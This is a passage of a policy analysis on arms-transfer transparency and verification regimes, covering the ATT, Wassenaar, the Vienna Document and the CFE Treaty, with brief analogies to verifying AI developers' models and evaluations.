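The ATT Monitor, an independent project that reviews the reports each year, calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it passes five tests. The government must publish it, break the data down by weapon type, name its trading partners, state whether the figures are authorisations or actual transfers, and give a number or a value for each transfer. Alexandra Marksteiner, the project's researcher, said at a United Nations press briefing (*Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report*, 2026) that only 26 parties, or 23 per cent, had passed for 2024. That is the lowest share since the treaty began, down from almost half for 2015.

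Of the 113 parties due to report for 2024, 36 failed because they had filed nothing when the Monitor made its count. About 24 more had restricted their reports and so failed the first test automatically. Another 27 or so failed because their published reports left out something the Monitor requires, which means only about half of the published reports passed.

The tests cover only treaty reports, so they can't show whether a voluntary system would have produced more or less detail. They do show that reports became less detailed even though the duty to report was binding. Article 13(3) requires governments to report but leaves them largely free to decide what to include.

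### Two reports, line by line

According to Stohl and Bramlett, Iceland's report for 2024 gives the total numbers of small arms exported and imported but, like every earlier Icelandic report, omits the partner countries, countries of origin and descriptions of the weapons. Italy's report for 2023 breaks its exports down by category and lists the buyers. Both countries report the exports they authorised, and Italy specifies that its figures are licences granted during the year.

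| Question | Iceland, 2024 | Italy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How many small arms did the government authorise for export? | Answered | Answered: 533,363 |
| Which countries may receive them? | Not answered | Answered, with a number for each |
| Which model are they? | Not answered | Not answered: the description column is blank |
| Did the weapons arrive? | Not answered | Not answered: a licence only permits delivery |
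| Can a reader compare the entry with the buyer's report? | No | Yes, if the buyer publishes one, though licences and deliveries may differ |
| Is one buyer acquiring an unusual quantity? | Not answered | Partly answered |

Italy's entries for heavy weapons are short. Under manned combat aircraft, one line lists "2" and "Azerbaijan" but no type, much like Russia's entry for Vietnam in the Register. Another entry lists 587 missiles for Hungary without naming the missile.

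The section on small arms opens with an aggregated total of 533,363 weapons and no destination. A reader who saw only that line, as in a report like Iceland's, would learn only that Italy sells a lot of small arms. The lines below it divide the same weapons by type and buyer, and they add up exactly to the total. They show that Qatar, a small Gulf state, accounts for 87 per cent of the weapons, with 305,000 pistols and 157,000 assault rifles.

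BICC (2016), a German peace research institute, argues that information about a "rapid and imbalanced accumulation of weapons" can give early warning of violent conflict. An entry like the one for Qatar should prompt a question that readers who have only the total would not know to ask. The answer may well be harmless, since a licence sets an upper limit and actual deliveries may be far smaller.

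The total protects secrets for the same reason. Qatar might not want its neighbours to know how many rifles it plans to buy, and an Italian manufacturer might not want competitors to know who its best customer is. The figure of 533,363 reveals neither, because it could represent one huge order or fifty modest ones. It protects less if readers already know most of the orders and can subtract them. Some governments withhold only some details. Norway published the type of some of its exports but gave the destination as "multiple states", and Botswana wrote that its imports came from "various" countries.

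Military spending reports have the same problem on a larger scale. The General Assembly set up a voluntary yearly exchange of spending figures in 1980, now called the UN Report on Military Expenditures. Governments can fill in a detailed form that separates personnel, operations, procurement and research, or they can give a single figure. A single figure lets neighbours see that a budget has jumped, and it includes money spent on home-built weapons, which the treaty reports omit. But neighbours can't tell from it whether the extra money went on pensions or missiles, and a government could double its missile purchases without changing the total if it cut spending elsewhere.

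An AI evaluation score reported without the tasks or the elicitation method is like a count of weapons that omits their type. In the hypothetical 200-task evaluation, a rival who sees only a score of 130 cannot tell which skills it reflects or how much it depended on the testers' effort. Two laboratories could both report 130 even though their models pose quite different dangers.

### The case for restricted reports and the case against

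On 27 May 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the treaty's annual conference, some delegations raised concerns about the growing number of restricted reports. The argument for allowing these reports is that they keep wary states in the system. A government that dislikes publicity can still inform more than a hundred other governments. The treaty's stated aim is to build confidence among its parties, which doesn't strictly require making reports public.

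The figures give this argument some support. States filed 53 reports for 2015 and 78 for 2024, and roughly 20 of the 25 additional reports were restricted. Based on the secretariat's percentages, restricted reports rose from about four to 24, while public ones rose only from about 49 to 54. Of the 22 governments that had restricted their 2024 reports by October 2025, ten had never published a report, though some had filed for several years and others had filed only their first few. These ten include Brazil, China, Nigeria and the Philippines, and are the most likely examples of states that report only because they can do so in private.

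Eight of the 22, including Croatia, Georgia and Latvia, fit the argument less well because they used to publish their reports and then stopped. Unless they would otherwise have quit reporting altogether, the option to restrict reports deprived the public of eight reports and gave the other parties nothing extra. The war in Ukraine can't be the main reason for the trend, because the restricted share had already peaked with the reports covering 2020, which were due nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion.

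Secrecy may not always be the motive either. Ten governments that restricted their treaty reports for 2024, among them Brazil, China, Lithuania and Slovakia, published data on the same year's transfers in the Register. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some parties want to hide their exports of small arms, which they don't have to report to the Register. That might explain why China restricted its report, since it published only its exports of major weapons, but Brazil, Lithuania and Slovakia all published exports of small arms in the Register. Some governments may just tick the same box every year. Stohl and Bramlett advise parties to check that they have classified their old reports correctly. Finland and Greece have recently gone back to publishing their treaty reports.

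The argument against restricting reports is that outsiders can no longer check them. Marksteiner told the United Nations briefing that her team cannot open the Brazilian or Chinese reports because it relies on public sources. Governments that are not parties to the treaty also have no right to see China's report. They include Russia and two of China's main rivals, the United States and India.

Each restricted report also makes it harder to confirm a transfer by comparing the exporter's report with the importer's. This check was already weak because there were so few import entries to compare. For 2024, the Monitor counted about 500,000 major weapons in the parties' public export reports but only 30,000 in their import reports. Marksteiner attributed the gap to the many large importers that have not joined the treaty.

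Withholding a single detail does less damage than restricting a whole report. In 15 of the 50 public reports for 2024, states acknowledged that something was missing. Belgium disclosed that it had sent Sidewinder missiles to Ukraine and withheld only the number. Sweden did much the same in a separate exchange run by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Its return, in the OSCE's *Information Exchange on Conventional Arms Transfers* (2025), names the RBS 70 missile and Latvia as the buyer but gives the quantity as "Classified". Readers of both entries can see that the quantity has been withheld. Poland left out all its donations to Ukraine but added a note saying so, which lets readers know that the gap does not mean zero.

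Stohl and Bramlett recommend this item-by-item approach instead of restricting entire reports. They also suggest that the secretariat publish anonymous totals from the restricted reports, so that the public would at least learn how much trade they cover. The parties may hesitate, since they have already dropped a plan for a searchable database of the public reports for lack of consensus. The ATT Monitor has built one instead.

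## The Wassenaar Arrangement: confidential notices and free-riding

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that confidentially tell one another about the weapons and sensitive technology they export, and about some of the sales they refuse. Its members include the United States, Russia, India and every EU country except Cyprus. It covers weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products, software and technology that also have military uses.

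The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, which the United States and its allies had used to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's 17 members closed it in March 1994, and Russia joined the talks on a replacement the following year. According to the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), 33 founding states agreed on the founding text, the Initial Elements, in July 1996. Members exchange information "on a voluntary basis" and apply the rules through their own laws.

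### What members report

Every six months, members report the arms they have delivered to states outside the group. They give the quantity, the recipient and, except for missiles, the model and type. The UN Register leaves the type optional. The Arrangement also covers small arms, and it includes warships from 150 tonnes, compared with 500 for the Register.

Russia's Register entry for Vietnam did not name the type of aircraft, but because Vietnam is not a member of the Arrangement, Russia had agreed to tell the other members the model. Outsiders cannot know whether it did, because members treat everything they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications.

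The exchange has a large gap because members do not have to report weapons they send to one another. It therefore leaves out the weapons they supply to Ukraine and have supplied to India since it joined.

Members keep a general list of dual-use goods and mark some items as sensitive or very sensitive. The timing and detail of a notice depend on the item and on whether the government approved the sale.

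| Decision on a sale to a non-member | When members report it | What they say about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, ordinary listed item | Twice a year, combined with other refusals | The country |
| Refused, sensitive item | Within 30 days if possible and 60 at most, one by one | Name, address, agents and stated use |
| Approved, sensitive item | Twice a year, combined with other approvals | The country |
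| Approved, sensitive item that another member refused to sell in the past three years | Within 30 days if possible and 60 at most | The Initial Elements do not specify |

Members also exchange more general information about countries outside the group. This can include the routes and companies a country uses to acquire technology, and which technology a weapons project still lacks.

### From a refusal to a rival's sale

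Suppose a company in state A wants to sell 40 infrared cameras, which are on the sensitive list, to a trading firm outside the group. The firm says it will use them to watch for forest fires. Officials in A suspect the firm will pass them to an army preparing an attack, so they refuse the export licence.

A first decides whether its reason for refusing falls under the Arrangement's purposes, which include preventing destabilising build-ups of arms. Here it does, so A has at most 60 days to notify the other 41 members. The notice gives the cameras' control-list number, a short description and the quantity. It also names the trading firm, any agents and the final user, and gives the stated use and the reason for the refusal.

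Only member governments may read the notice. If the trading firm approaches a manufacturer in state B, officials there can recognise its name and check the story about forest fires more carefully. Without the notice, the firm could try one country after another, and the order would look ordinary to each.

B may still approve the sale, because the Initial Elements make each transfer "the sole responsibility" of the member concerned, and A's refusal does not oblige other members to refuse. But if B approves an "essentially identical" transaction within three years of the refusal, it must tell all the other members, again within 60 days. Export officials call such a sale undercutting.

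B does not have to consult A beforehand or justify its decision, and the cameras may have arrived by the time A hears of the approval. The rule makes undercutting embarrassing at most. The Initial Elements do not define "essentially identical", so B might also avoid reporting the approval by arguing that 60 cameras with a different lens are a different transaction. For ordinary listed items, members have no duty to report undercutting.

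Undercutting leaves A worse off than if nobody had refused, because its company has lost the order and the army has the cameras anyway. A government that expects this has less reason to refuse the next sale. The notice can also make undercutting more likely, since B's officials learn from it that a customer is still looking for 40 cameras. The duty of confidentiality covers any use members make of the information, but A would struggle to find out whether B had passed the tip to a manufacturer.

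A notice that an AI developer had withheld a model would carry a similar risk. Other developers would learn from it to test their own models for the same dangerous ability before release, but they would also learn that the ability is achievable and, if the notice described the model, where to look for it. The risk may be greater than with the cameras, because B's manufacturers already know how to make cameras, while a rival developer may not have known that such a model was possible.

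### What is known of the results

Confidentiality makes the Arrangement hard to judge. If B's officials read A's notice and turn the trading firm away, the public does not find out. Outsiders also cannot count the refusals that other members later undercut.

The best evidence is old and covers four export-control regimes together, including Wassenaar. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the regimes often lacked the basic information needed to judge whether their actions were working. Members' reports on licences were incomplete or late, and the regimes lacked information on when and how members put agreed changes into their own rules. A member could therefore refuse a sale without knowing whether another member controlled the item.

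Boese's *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak* also reports a more favourable finding from the study, that experts inside and outside government believed the four regimes had helped to set export standards and had kept dangerous goods from some governments. This is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of people who work in the field, and the auditors thought the actual effect was difficult to measure.

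The regimes also have no means of enforcement. GAO cited Russia's export of nuclear fuel to India, which clearly violated Russia's commitments under another regime. Wassenaar's commitments are voluntary too, so members can respond to a violation only with complaints and diplomatic pressure.

Suppliers outside the group limit what the arrangement can achieve, even if every member complies fully. China, a major exporter of both arms and electronics, is not a member, so it neither sends nor receives refusal notices and has no duty to report a sale that undercuts a member's refusal. If all 42 members turned the trading firm away, it could still try a Chinese manufacturer. Membership would put China under the same reporting rules, but it would also let China read the notices that members now file when they refuse sales to Chinese buyers.

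### Russia's veto and the controls outside the group

Members decide everything by consensus, including whether to admit a state or add an item to the control lists. GAO warned in 2002 that this let a single member block reform. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in its briefing *EU updates dual-use control list* that Russia has vetoed updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The veto has not stopped all work. At their December 2025 meeting, members revised the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, among others, and removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. They also continued to exchange information on arms and dual-use transfers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* calls the recent changes to the regimes' lists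 incremental, but says that a Russian veto held up several additions to Wassenaar's list. Russia seems to use its veto on membership as well. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a Montenegrin government document as saying that Russia has obstructed new admissions "for some time".

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed continuing the Arrangement without Russia, according to a think-tank analysis that WorldECR (2024) summarised under the name "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member at the end of 2025. The Initial Elements contain no procedure for expelling a state, and adding such a procedure would require consensus.

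Russia's membership also affects the refusal notices. Members have to report only refused sales to non-members, so a refusal to sell directly to Russia needs no notice. But suppose a member refuses to sell electronics to a trader in a non-member country because it expects the trader to ship them on to Russia. Under the rules, Russia should receive the notice, including the trader's name and the reason for the refusal. Outsiders cannot tell whether members still report such refusals in full.

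Several governments have adopted the controls that Russia blocked. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Finland wrote national lists, which Hogan Lovells says may differ in wording and coverage. Other EU states can also require licences for items on these lists (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

The EU then added blocked items to its common list. EU law allows the European Commission to amend that list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in bodies such as Wassenaar or by treaty, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. The lack of consensus at Wassenaar might therefore have been an obstacle, but in May 2025 all the EU governments told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". *Commission Delegated Regulation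 (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites this as a ground for the new list, which took effect that November.

The EU did the same a year later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the additions included equipment for making advanced chips and some of the chips. The changes took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a trade-software company.

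Each member decides on its own exports, so members can control items beyond the agreed lists, just as they can undercut one another. However, they have to send notices only about items on the agreed lists. If the Netherlands refuses to export a chip-making machine that the EU has listed but Wassenaar has not, the Arrangement does not require it to tell Japan or South Korea. Neither of them would have to report selling a similar machine to the same buyer. The new EU lists therefore restore some of the controls that Russia blocked, but not the notices that would have gone with them.

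### A model of free-riding

Free-riding means benefiting from others' reports while reporting little or nothing oneself. A closed exchange such as Wassenaar can discourage it by denying non-reporters access to those reports. A small model with five states shows how this works and when it fails.

Each of five states can write one report. A state that writes one loses 3 points in staff time and secrecy, and each of the other four gains 1 point if it can read the report. If all five write, each loses 3 points and gains 4, for a net gain of 1. If nobody writes, each gets 0.

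The table gives one state's result, depending on how many of the other four report.

| Others who report | Public reports: it reports | Public reports: it stays silent | Closed exchange: it reports | Closed exchange: it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

When reports are public, a state's payoff is 3 higher if it stays silent, whatever the others do. All five states therefore stay silent, and each misses the gain of 1 it would have had if all had reported.

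In a closed exchange, a state that doesn't report can't read the others' reports and gets 0. If the other four report, a state gains 1 by joining them, so none has a reason to drop out. But universal silence is also stable, because a state that reports alone loses 3. Its payoff rises by 1 for each other state that reports, so it breaks even with three others and gains only with all four.

A closed exchange therefore needs enough members at the start. If states join one at a time, the early ones lose out and may leave before the later ones join. They can avoid this by agreeing that nobody reports until all five have signed, and that all reports are then due on the same day.

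They also need to trust that the others will report. If a state thinks that each of the other four will report with probability *p*, it expects to gain 4*p* and lose 3, so reporting is worthwhile only if *p* is above 75 per cent. A larger group requires less trust in each member. With 33 states, the number that founded Wassenaar, a state would expect to gain 32*p*, and *p* would need to be only a little above 9 per cent. This assumes that the loss stays at 3, although secrets are harder to keep among 33 governments than among five.

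Exclusion also wastes information. If four states report and the fifth does not, letting the fifth read the reports would, in this model, raise its payoff by 4 without lowering the others'. The four exclude it only to give it a reason to report.

Wassenaar excludes non-members, but unlike the model, its Initial Elements do not exclude members that fail to report. A member government can read the others' notices and send few of its own, so it has much the same incentive to underreport as it would under public reporting. One would expect such a rule to lead to incomplete reports like those GAO found, though understaffed licensing offices could also cause them.

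The model also leaves out reputation. In the model, nobody reports publicly, yet dozens of governments still file with the UN Register each year, despite the long decline. Some presumably want to look responsible, or hope that their neighbours will follow. If domestic law already requires a government to compile the figures for its parliament, the added burden of sending them abroad may also be far below the model's value of 3.

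How much a member stands to lose by reporting can also depend on who reads the report. A member might readily tell Canada which trader it suspects of supplying Russia, but hesitate to tell Russia.

False reports are a more serious omission, because a closed exchange gives states a new reason to write them. Suppose a state loses nothing by inventing a report and the others cannot tell. If the other four report honestly, it gains 4 from reading their reports, compared with 1 if it had also reported honestly. If all five invent their reports, none learns anything, even though all have filed on time. Closing the exchange to non-reporters therefore helps only if members can tell real reports from invented ones.

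## The Vienna Document and the CFE Treaty: reports checked by inspection

Two European agreements address the problem of false reports by letting states send inspectors to check them. Under the Vienna Document, states tell one another what forces they have and when they will hold large exercises. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) also limited how many heavy weapons its members could keep. Both date from 1990, when the cold war was ending but NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact still had tens of thousands of tanks facing each other.

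### What states report under the Vienna Document

All 57 OSCE members have adopted the Vienna Document, which binds them politically but not legally. They have updated it four times, most recently in 2011, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). It applies to all of Europe and Central Asia, except that in Russia it covers only the territory west of the Ural Mountains.

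By 15 December each year, every state sends the others data on how it organises its forces, how many people serve in them and what major weapons they have. It also reports any change to a unit's structure that will last more than 21 days. The data cover weapons a state already holds, whoever made them, so they include a domestically made tank once it reaches a unit. The UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty can miss such a tank.

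States must also announce large exercises in writing at least 42 days ahead, and they must invite other states to observe exercises above a higher threshold. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the thresholds for observation, and the OSCE's text of the 1999 version has the same notification thresholds as the current one.

| What takes part | Notify other states from | Invite observers from |
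|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious or helicopter landing or a parachute drop | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Reaching any one of these figures is enough. An exercise with 10,000 troops and 310 tanks needs observers because of its tanks, while one with 12,000 troops and 200 tanks needs only a notice. However, the figures apply to forces that train in "a single activity" under a single operational command. The rules mainly cover land forces, so a naval or air exercise of any size can fall outside them unless it includes a landing or a parachute assault.

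Inspectors can check these reports in two ways. In an inspection, they look at an area where they think a notable military activity may be under way. In an evaluation visit, they visit a unit and compare it with the yearly data. Each year, a state has to accept only three inspections and, depending on how many units it has, between one and 15 evaluation visits.

Three inspections a year is very few for a country the size of Russia. All the other states share this quota, so if three other states have inspected a country by the summer, a worried neighbour has no right to inspect it until January.

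### Asking about unusual activity

A state can also ask another state about "unusual and unscheduled" activities that worry it, if they are militarily significant and take place outside the forces' normal peacetime locations. In its request, the state explains its concern and, as far as it can, gives the type of activity and the place. The other state must reply within 48 hours, and both the request and the reply go to every OSCE member.

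If the reply does not settle the matter, the state that raised the question can ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. Either side can then call a meeting of all OSCE states, again within 48 hours. A government that acts promptly at each stage can get from a first question to a full meeting in about six days. The full meeting may recommend ways of "stabilizing the situation and halting activities that give rise to concern", but it cannot impose them.

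A state can also invite others to see an area for themselves. Ukraine did so in March 2014, when Russian soldiers without insignia were taking control of Crimea. Thirty OSCE states sent 56 unarmed people, but armed men at the checkpoints refused to let them in. Ukraine had the right to invite them because Crimea was its territory, but it no longer controlled the roads there.

### The CFE Treaty's limits and declarations

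NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set the same ceilings for each alliance between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. NTI, an American non-proliferation group, notes that no more than 16,500 of each alliance's tanks could be in active units. The rest had to be in storage, where an army would need more time to ready them.

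The overall ceilings alone would have allowed one side to mass its tanks near a border, so the treaty also set limits for four zones. Simonet (2025) describes separate limits for Europe's northern and south-eastern flanks, meant to prevent local build-ups and encirclement.

Each December the parties told one another what they held, by unit and by site. This made the declarations much easier to check than a national total. If a government declares 31 tanks at a particular barracks, an inspector can go there and count them, whereas confirming a national total of 5,000 would require touring the whole country.

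The treaty led to large cuts. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, puts the number of weapons eliminated at more than 72,000, equal to almost half of the 157,600 that the treaty allowed the two alliances combined. According to the OSCE's text of a 1999 agreement to adapt the treaty, the parties had met the original ceilings.

States would probably have given up some of these weapons anyway, since the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and armies shrank across Europe. A history of the American agency that carried out the inspections, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes most of the fall in troop numbers in those years to causes outside the treaty. But inspectors watched states cut up or convert their surplus weapons, so neighbours could be confident the weapons were gone.

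The number of inspections is less certain. NATO (2006) counted more than 3,500 by March 2006, and Simonet gives more than 5,500 after 20 years of the treaty. Early totals are probably too low, because until June 1994 nobody systematically recorded the inspections that eastern states carried out on one another.

### How inspecting a few sites deters false reports

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes the treaty's four types of inspection. Two dealt with the destruction of surplus weapons and the conversion of aircraft and helicopters. The declared-site inspection was the most important for checking the yearly data. A state could not refuse one, though a quota limited how many it had to accept.

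An inspection could begin as little as 44 hours after the first notice. According to the inspection agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, this time broke down as follows:

- The inspecting state gave 36 hours' notice that a team was coming.
- The team spent at least an hour at the point of entry before it named the site it wanted to see.
- The host then had at least six hours to prepare the site.
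- The team received a one-hour briefing and began to count.

The host knew a day and a half ahead that inspectors would arrive, but might learn which site they would inspect only seven hours before the inspection began. That was enough time to tidy a barracks, but the host would struggle to move a battalion's tanks without anyone noticing.

This is why a small sample can discourage false reports. Suppose a state has 100 declared sites, and declares 30 tanks at one of them but keeps 60 there. If inspectors visit ten sites a year, they will probably miss that one. But 30 extra tanks have little military value, and to hide a useful number the state would have to file false reports for many sites, which makes it much more likely that inspectors will visit at least one. The state also cannot limit its false reports to sites that won't be inspected, because it does not know where the inspectors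 will go. A SIPRI study of the treaty calculates how the chance of detection depends on the number of inspections.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after a violation is discovered. The CFE Treaty had a Joint Consultative Group to discuss disputes, but no court or penalties. A state caught with 30 extra tanks risked mainly its reputation and a matching response from its neighbours. Those risks would matter much more to a government that wanted the treaty to survive than to one preparing to leave it.

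Even at a declared site, the two sides could disagree over what inspectors were entitled to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* recounts a visit by Major Ronald Tait's American team to a Czech tank regiment at Praslavice in July 1993. The hosts gave the team a diagram that limited the declared site to the regiment's own area within the military facility, and said that the fence around the regiment marked the site's edge. Tait recorded an "ambiguity" in his report and finished the inspection.

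The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access* describes American inspectors having the same argument with Russian officers during the first round of inspections. They handled it sensibly. The inspectors decided whether to record an ambiguity, the hosts decided what response to add, and the report included both accounts. Other governments could then see that the count covered only the area inside the fence, rather than reading only that the inspection had succeeded.

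### Weapons outside the declared sites

Inspections of declared sites reveal little about weapons that a state has left out of its declaration. If a state keeps 500 tanks in an undeclared forest depot, inspectors could visit every declared site and find nothing wrong, even though the state's report is false.

The treaty addressed this with challenge inspections, in which a team could ask to inspect an area of up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. The host had two hours to accept or refuse. A refusal might raise suspicion, but it could protect a legitimate secret, such as a research centre with no tanks. The parties could also use satellites, and the treaty banned them from concealing weapons in ways that would impede such monitoring, as NTI notes. Satellites can spot a large tank park but may miss vehicles in sheds.

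The problem arose before the treaty took effect. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It also transferred some army divisions to the navy's coastal defence forces and argued that their tanks did not count. Other signatories objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet government settled the dispute with a legally binding commitment. The other signatories could object because the weapons were too bulky to hide, and Western governments, which had counted them for years, noticed that the declared totals were lower than expected.

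War created another kind of undeclared holding. Armenian forces controlled Nagorno-Karabakh, which other states recognised as part of Azerbaijan, so Azerbaijan could not take inspectors there. In its compliance report on 2010, the US government (2011) linked the conflict to much of the treaty equipment that it called "uncontrolled and unaccounted for". NATO allies inspected Armenian forces five times that year, but inspections of Armenia's declared sites could not account for weapons that no government had declared.

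AI models would make undeclared holdings a much larger problem. An inspector who counts 31 tanks at a barracks knows that those tanks are not also somewhere else. But a developer can copy a model to another data centre, improve the copy without declaring it, and show inspectors the original. Inspectors' tests might also fail to reveal the full ability of the model they are shown. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should draw on the Document for confidence-building measures on military AI. The Document's notices and its procedure for asking questions could carry over fairly easily, but its inspections depend on countable objects that stay in one place.

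### Exercises just below the level

Because the Vienna Document's levels are fixed, a state can avoid observers by declaring an exercise just below 13,000 troops, or by dividing a large exercise into several smaller ones with separate commands.

Western governments accused Russia and Belarus of doing this with Zapad 2017, a joint exercise that ran from 14 to 20 September. The two countries declared 12,700 troops, enough to require a notice but 300 short of the level that requires inviting observers. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said beforehand that more than 100,000 would take part. Independent analysts later gave lower estimates, though still well above the declared figure.

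Both sides could have been counting correctly. Russia held other drills in the same weeks, including some by its Northern Fleet and airborne forces. NATO governments regarded these as parts of one large rehearsal for war, while Russia treated them as separate. If each drill had its own command, Russia could argue from the Vienna Document's wording that the others didn't belong in the total. To settle the question, outsiders would have needed access to the command arrangements, which they could not have learned by counting soldiers.

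Belarus invited observers from several neighbouring countries, although the number of troops it had declared did not require it to. The observers could watch the part of the exercise in Belarus, but they could not determine from that how many troops were training in Russia.

Snap exercises offer an even simpler way around the rules. If commanders do not warn their own troops about an exercise, the state need not give 42 days' notice and can notify the other states when the exercise begins. This exception makes sense, because an army cannot test how quickly its units respond if it announces the test six weeks ahead, but it also covers the sudden troop movements that worry neighbours most. On 26 February 2014, the day before armed men seized the parliament building in Crimea, Russia ordered a snap check involving about 150,000 troops in its western and central military districts.

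The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could be more open about such checks and allow full observation of its major exercises. States could also tighten the rules themselves, but Russia and NATO have never wanted to do so at the same time. Before 2014 Russia proposed several updates, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. The United States and its allies changed their minds later in the decade, and in 2019 Germany and 33 other states proposed a package of changes, which Russia rejected.

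Lower troop thresholds would make it harder to evade the rules by splitting an exercise, since each part would have to be smaller. They would not help much with newer weapons, because a missile unit with a few hundred soldiers can threaten a capital while staying far below the 9,000-troop threshold. Graef (2025), writing for the European Leadership Network, wants the OSCE to reassess its notification and observation rules, citing drones and long-range precision strikes as new challenges.

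### Unanswered requests before the invasion of Ukraine

Several states used the procedure for unusual activities in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. Russia said it was free to move forces on its own territory. On 22 April its defence minister announced that the troops would return to their bases, although some of their equipment stayed behind. A second build-up began in the autumn, and states used the procedure again in December.

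Inspections stopped in January 2022. Russia refused a Latvian inspection request that month, according to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*, and suspended its participation in the Document, citing the pandemic. Meanwhile, Russian units were arriving in Belarus for a joint exercise, which Russia's defence ministry said would stay within the Document's levels. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, expected 30,000 Russian combat troops there, more than twice the number that would require observers.

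On 10 February, the day the exercise began, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus to explain it. Ukraine sent Russia its own request the next day. On 13 February, after the 48 hours had passed, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that Russia had not answered, and he asked for a meeting. Russia did not attend the talks that followed. At a special meeting of OSCE states on 18 February, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine.

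The exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay. Four days later some of them crossed the border into Ukraine. Russia made its suspension of the Vienna Document permanent in March.

Ukraine had followed the Document's procedure almost exactly, and within the roughly six days it should take. It got a public record of Russia's silence, but no explanation or delay.

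### Russia's exit from the CFE Treaty

By then, no one had been able to inspect Russian forces under the CFE Treaty for 14 years. Russia had already exceeded its limits in the Caucasus from 1994, when it sent heavy weapons there for its war in Chechnya. The treaty was also outdated, because it divided Europe between two alliances, one of which no longer existed.

In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version of the CFE Treaty with limits for each country. At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members declined to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew them, while Russia argued that ratification and withdrawal were separate matters. Russia also complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had no limits because they had never joined the original treaty.

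Russia gave notice on 14 July 2007 that it would suspend the CFE Treaty, and stopped applying it on 12 December. The treaty has a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Russia argued that a state with the right to withdraw must also have the right to suspend. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* records objections from the United States, Canada, Türkiye and others.

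For nearly four years, the other parties kept sending Russia their data without receiving any from it under the treaty. A closed exchange should prevent this kind of free-riding. In November 2011 the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and other states stopped giving Russia their data and accepting its inspectors, but continued to do both with everyone else. Britain said it hoped this would encourage Russia to return.

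It did not. Russia may have cared more about escaping limits on its own forces than about reading NATO's tank numbers, many of which it could learn from satellites, parliaments and the press. Russia could also still get similar data under the Vienna Document. In 2015 it left the treaty's consultative group too.

Russia announced its full withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 9 June 2023, effective 7 November. Its formal notice blamed NATO's expansion and called Finland's accession to the alliance "the last straw". On the day the withdrawal took effect, NATO condemned it and said that its members intended to suspend the treaty, since it would be "unsustainable" for them to observe it while Russia did not. They based their suspensions on a fundamental change of circumstances, which international law recognises as a ground for suspending a treaty.

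The treaty has not formally ended, but by August 2026, 26 of the 29 remaining parties had given notice of suspension, most recently Kazakhstan in December 2025. The Dutch record lists no such notice from Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine. The treaty therefore no longer provides a check on the balance of forces in Europe.

This harmed more than relations with Russia. In a 2023 post that Rosa Hernández quotes, Graef wrote that the treaty's remaining value lay in its information exchange and inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty* warned that losing the treaty would end verifiable insight into the forces of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Moldova.

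The Vienna Document has lasted better than the CFE Treaty. In December 2025 the German foreign office said it still applied to all 57 states. Russia does not implement it, and Armenia and Azerbaijan do so only to a limited extent, but other members still carry out many visits and inspections.

### Did the regimes fail?

Neither regime prevented the largest war in Europe since 1945. It is fair to judge the CFE Treaty by that outcome, because its preamble names eliminating the ability to launch a surprise attack as a high priority. But Russia had stopped accepting the treaty's inspections long before it invaded Ukraine, so the invasion provides little evidence about whether inspections work while states accept them. It does show that a state can leave when the limits become inconvenient, and that the others may have no good way to bring it back.

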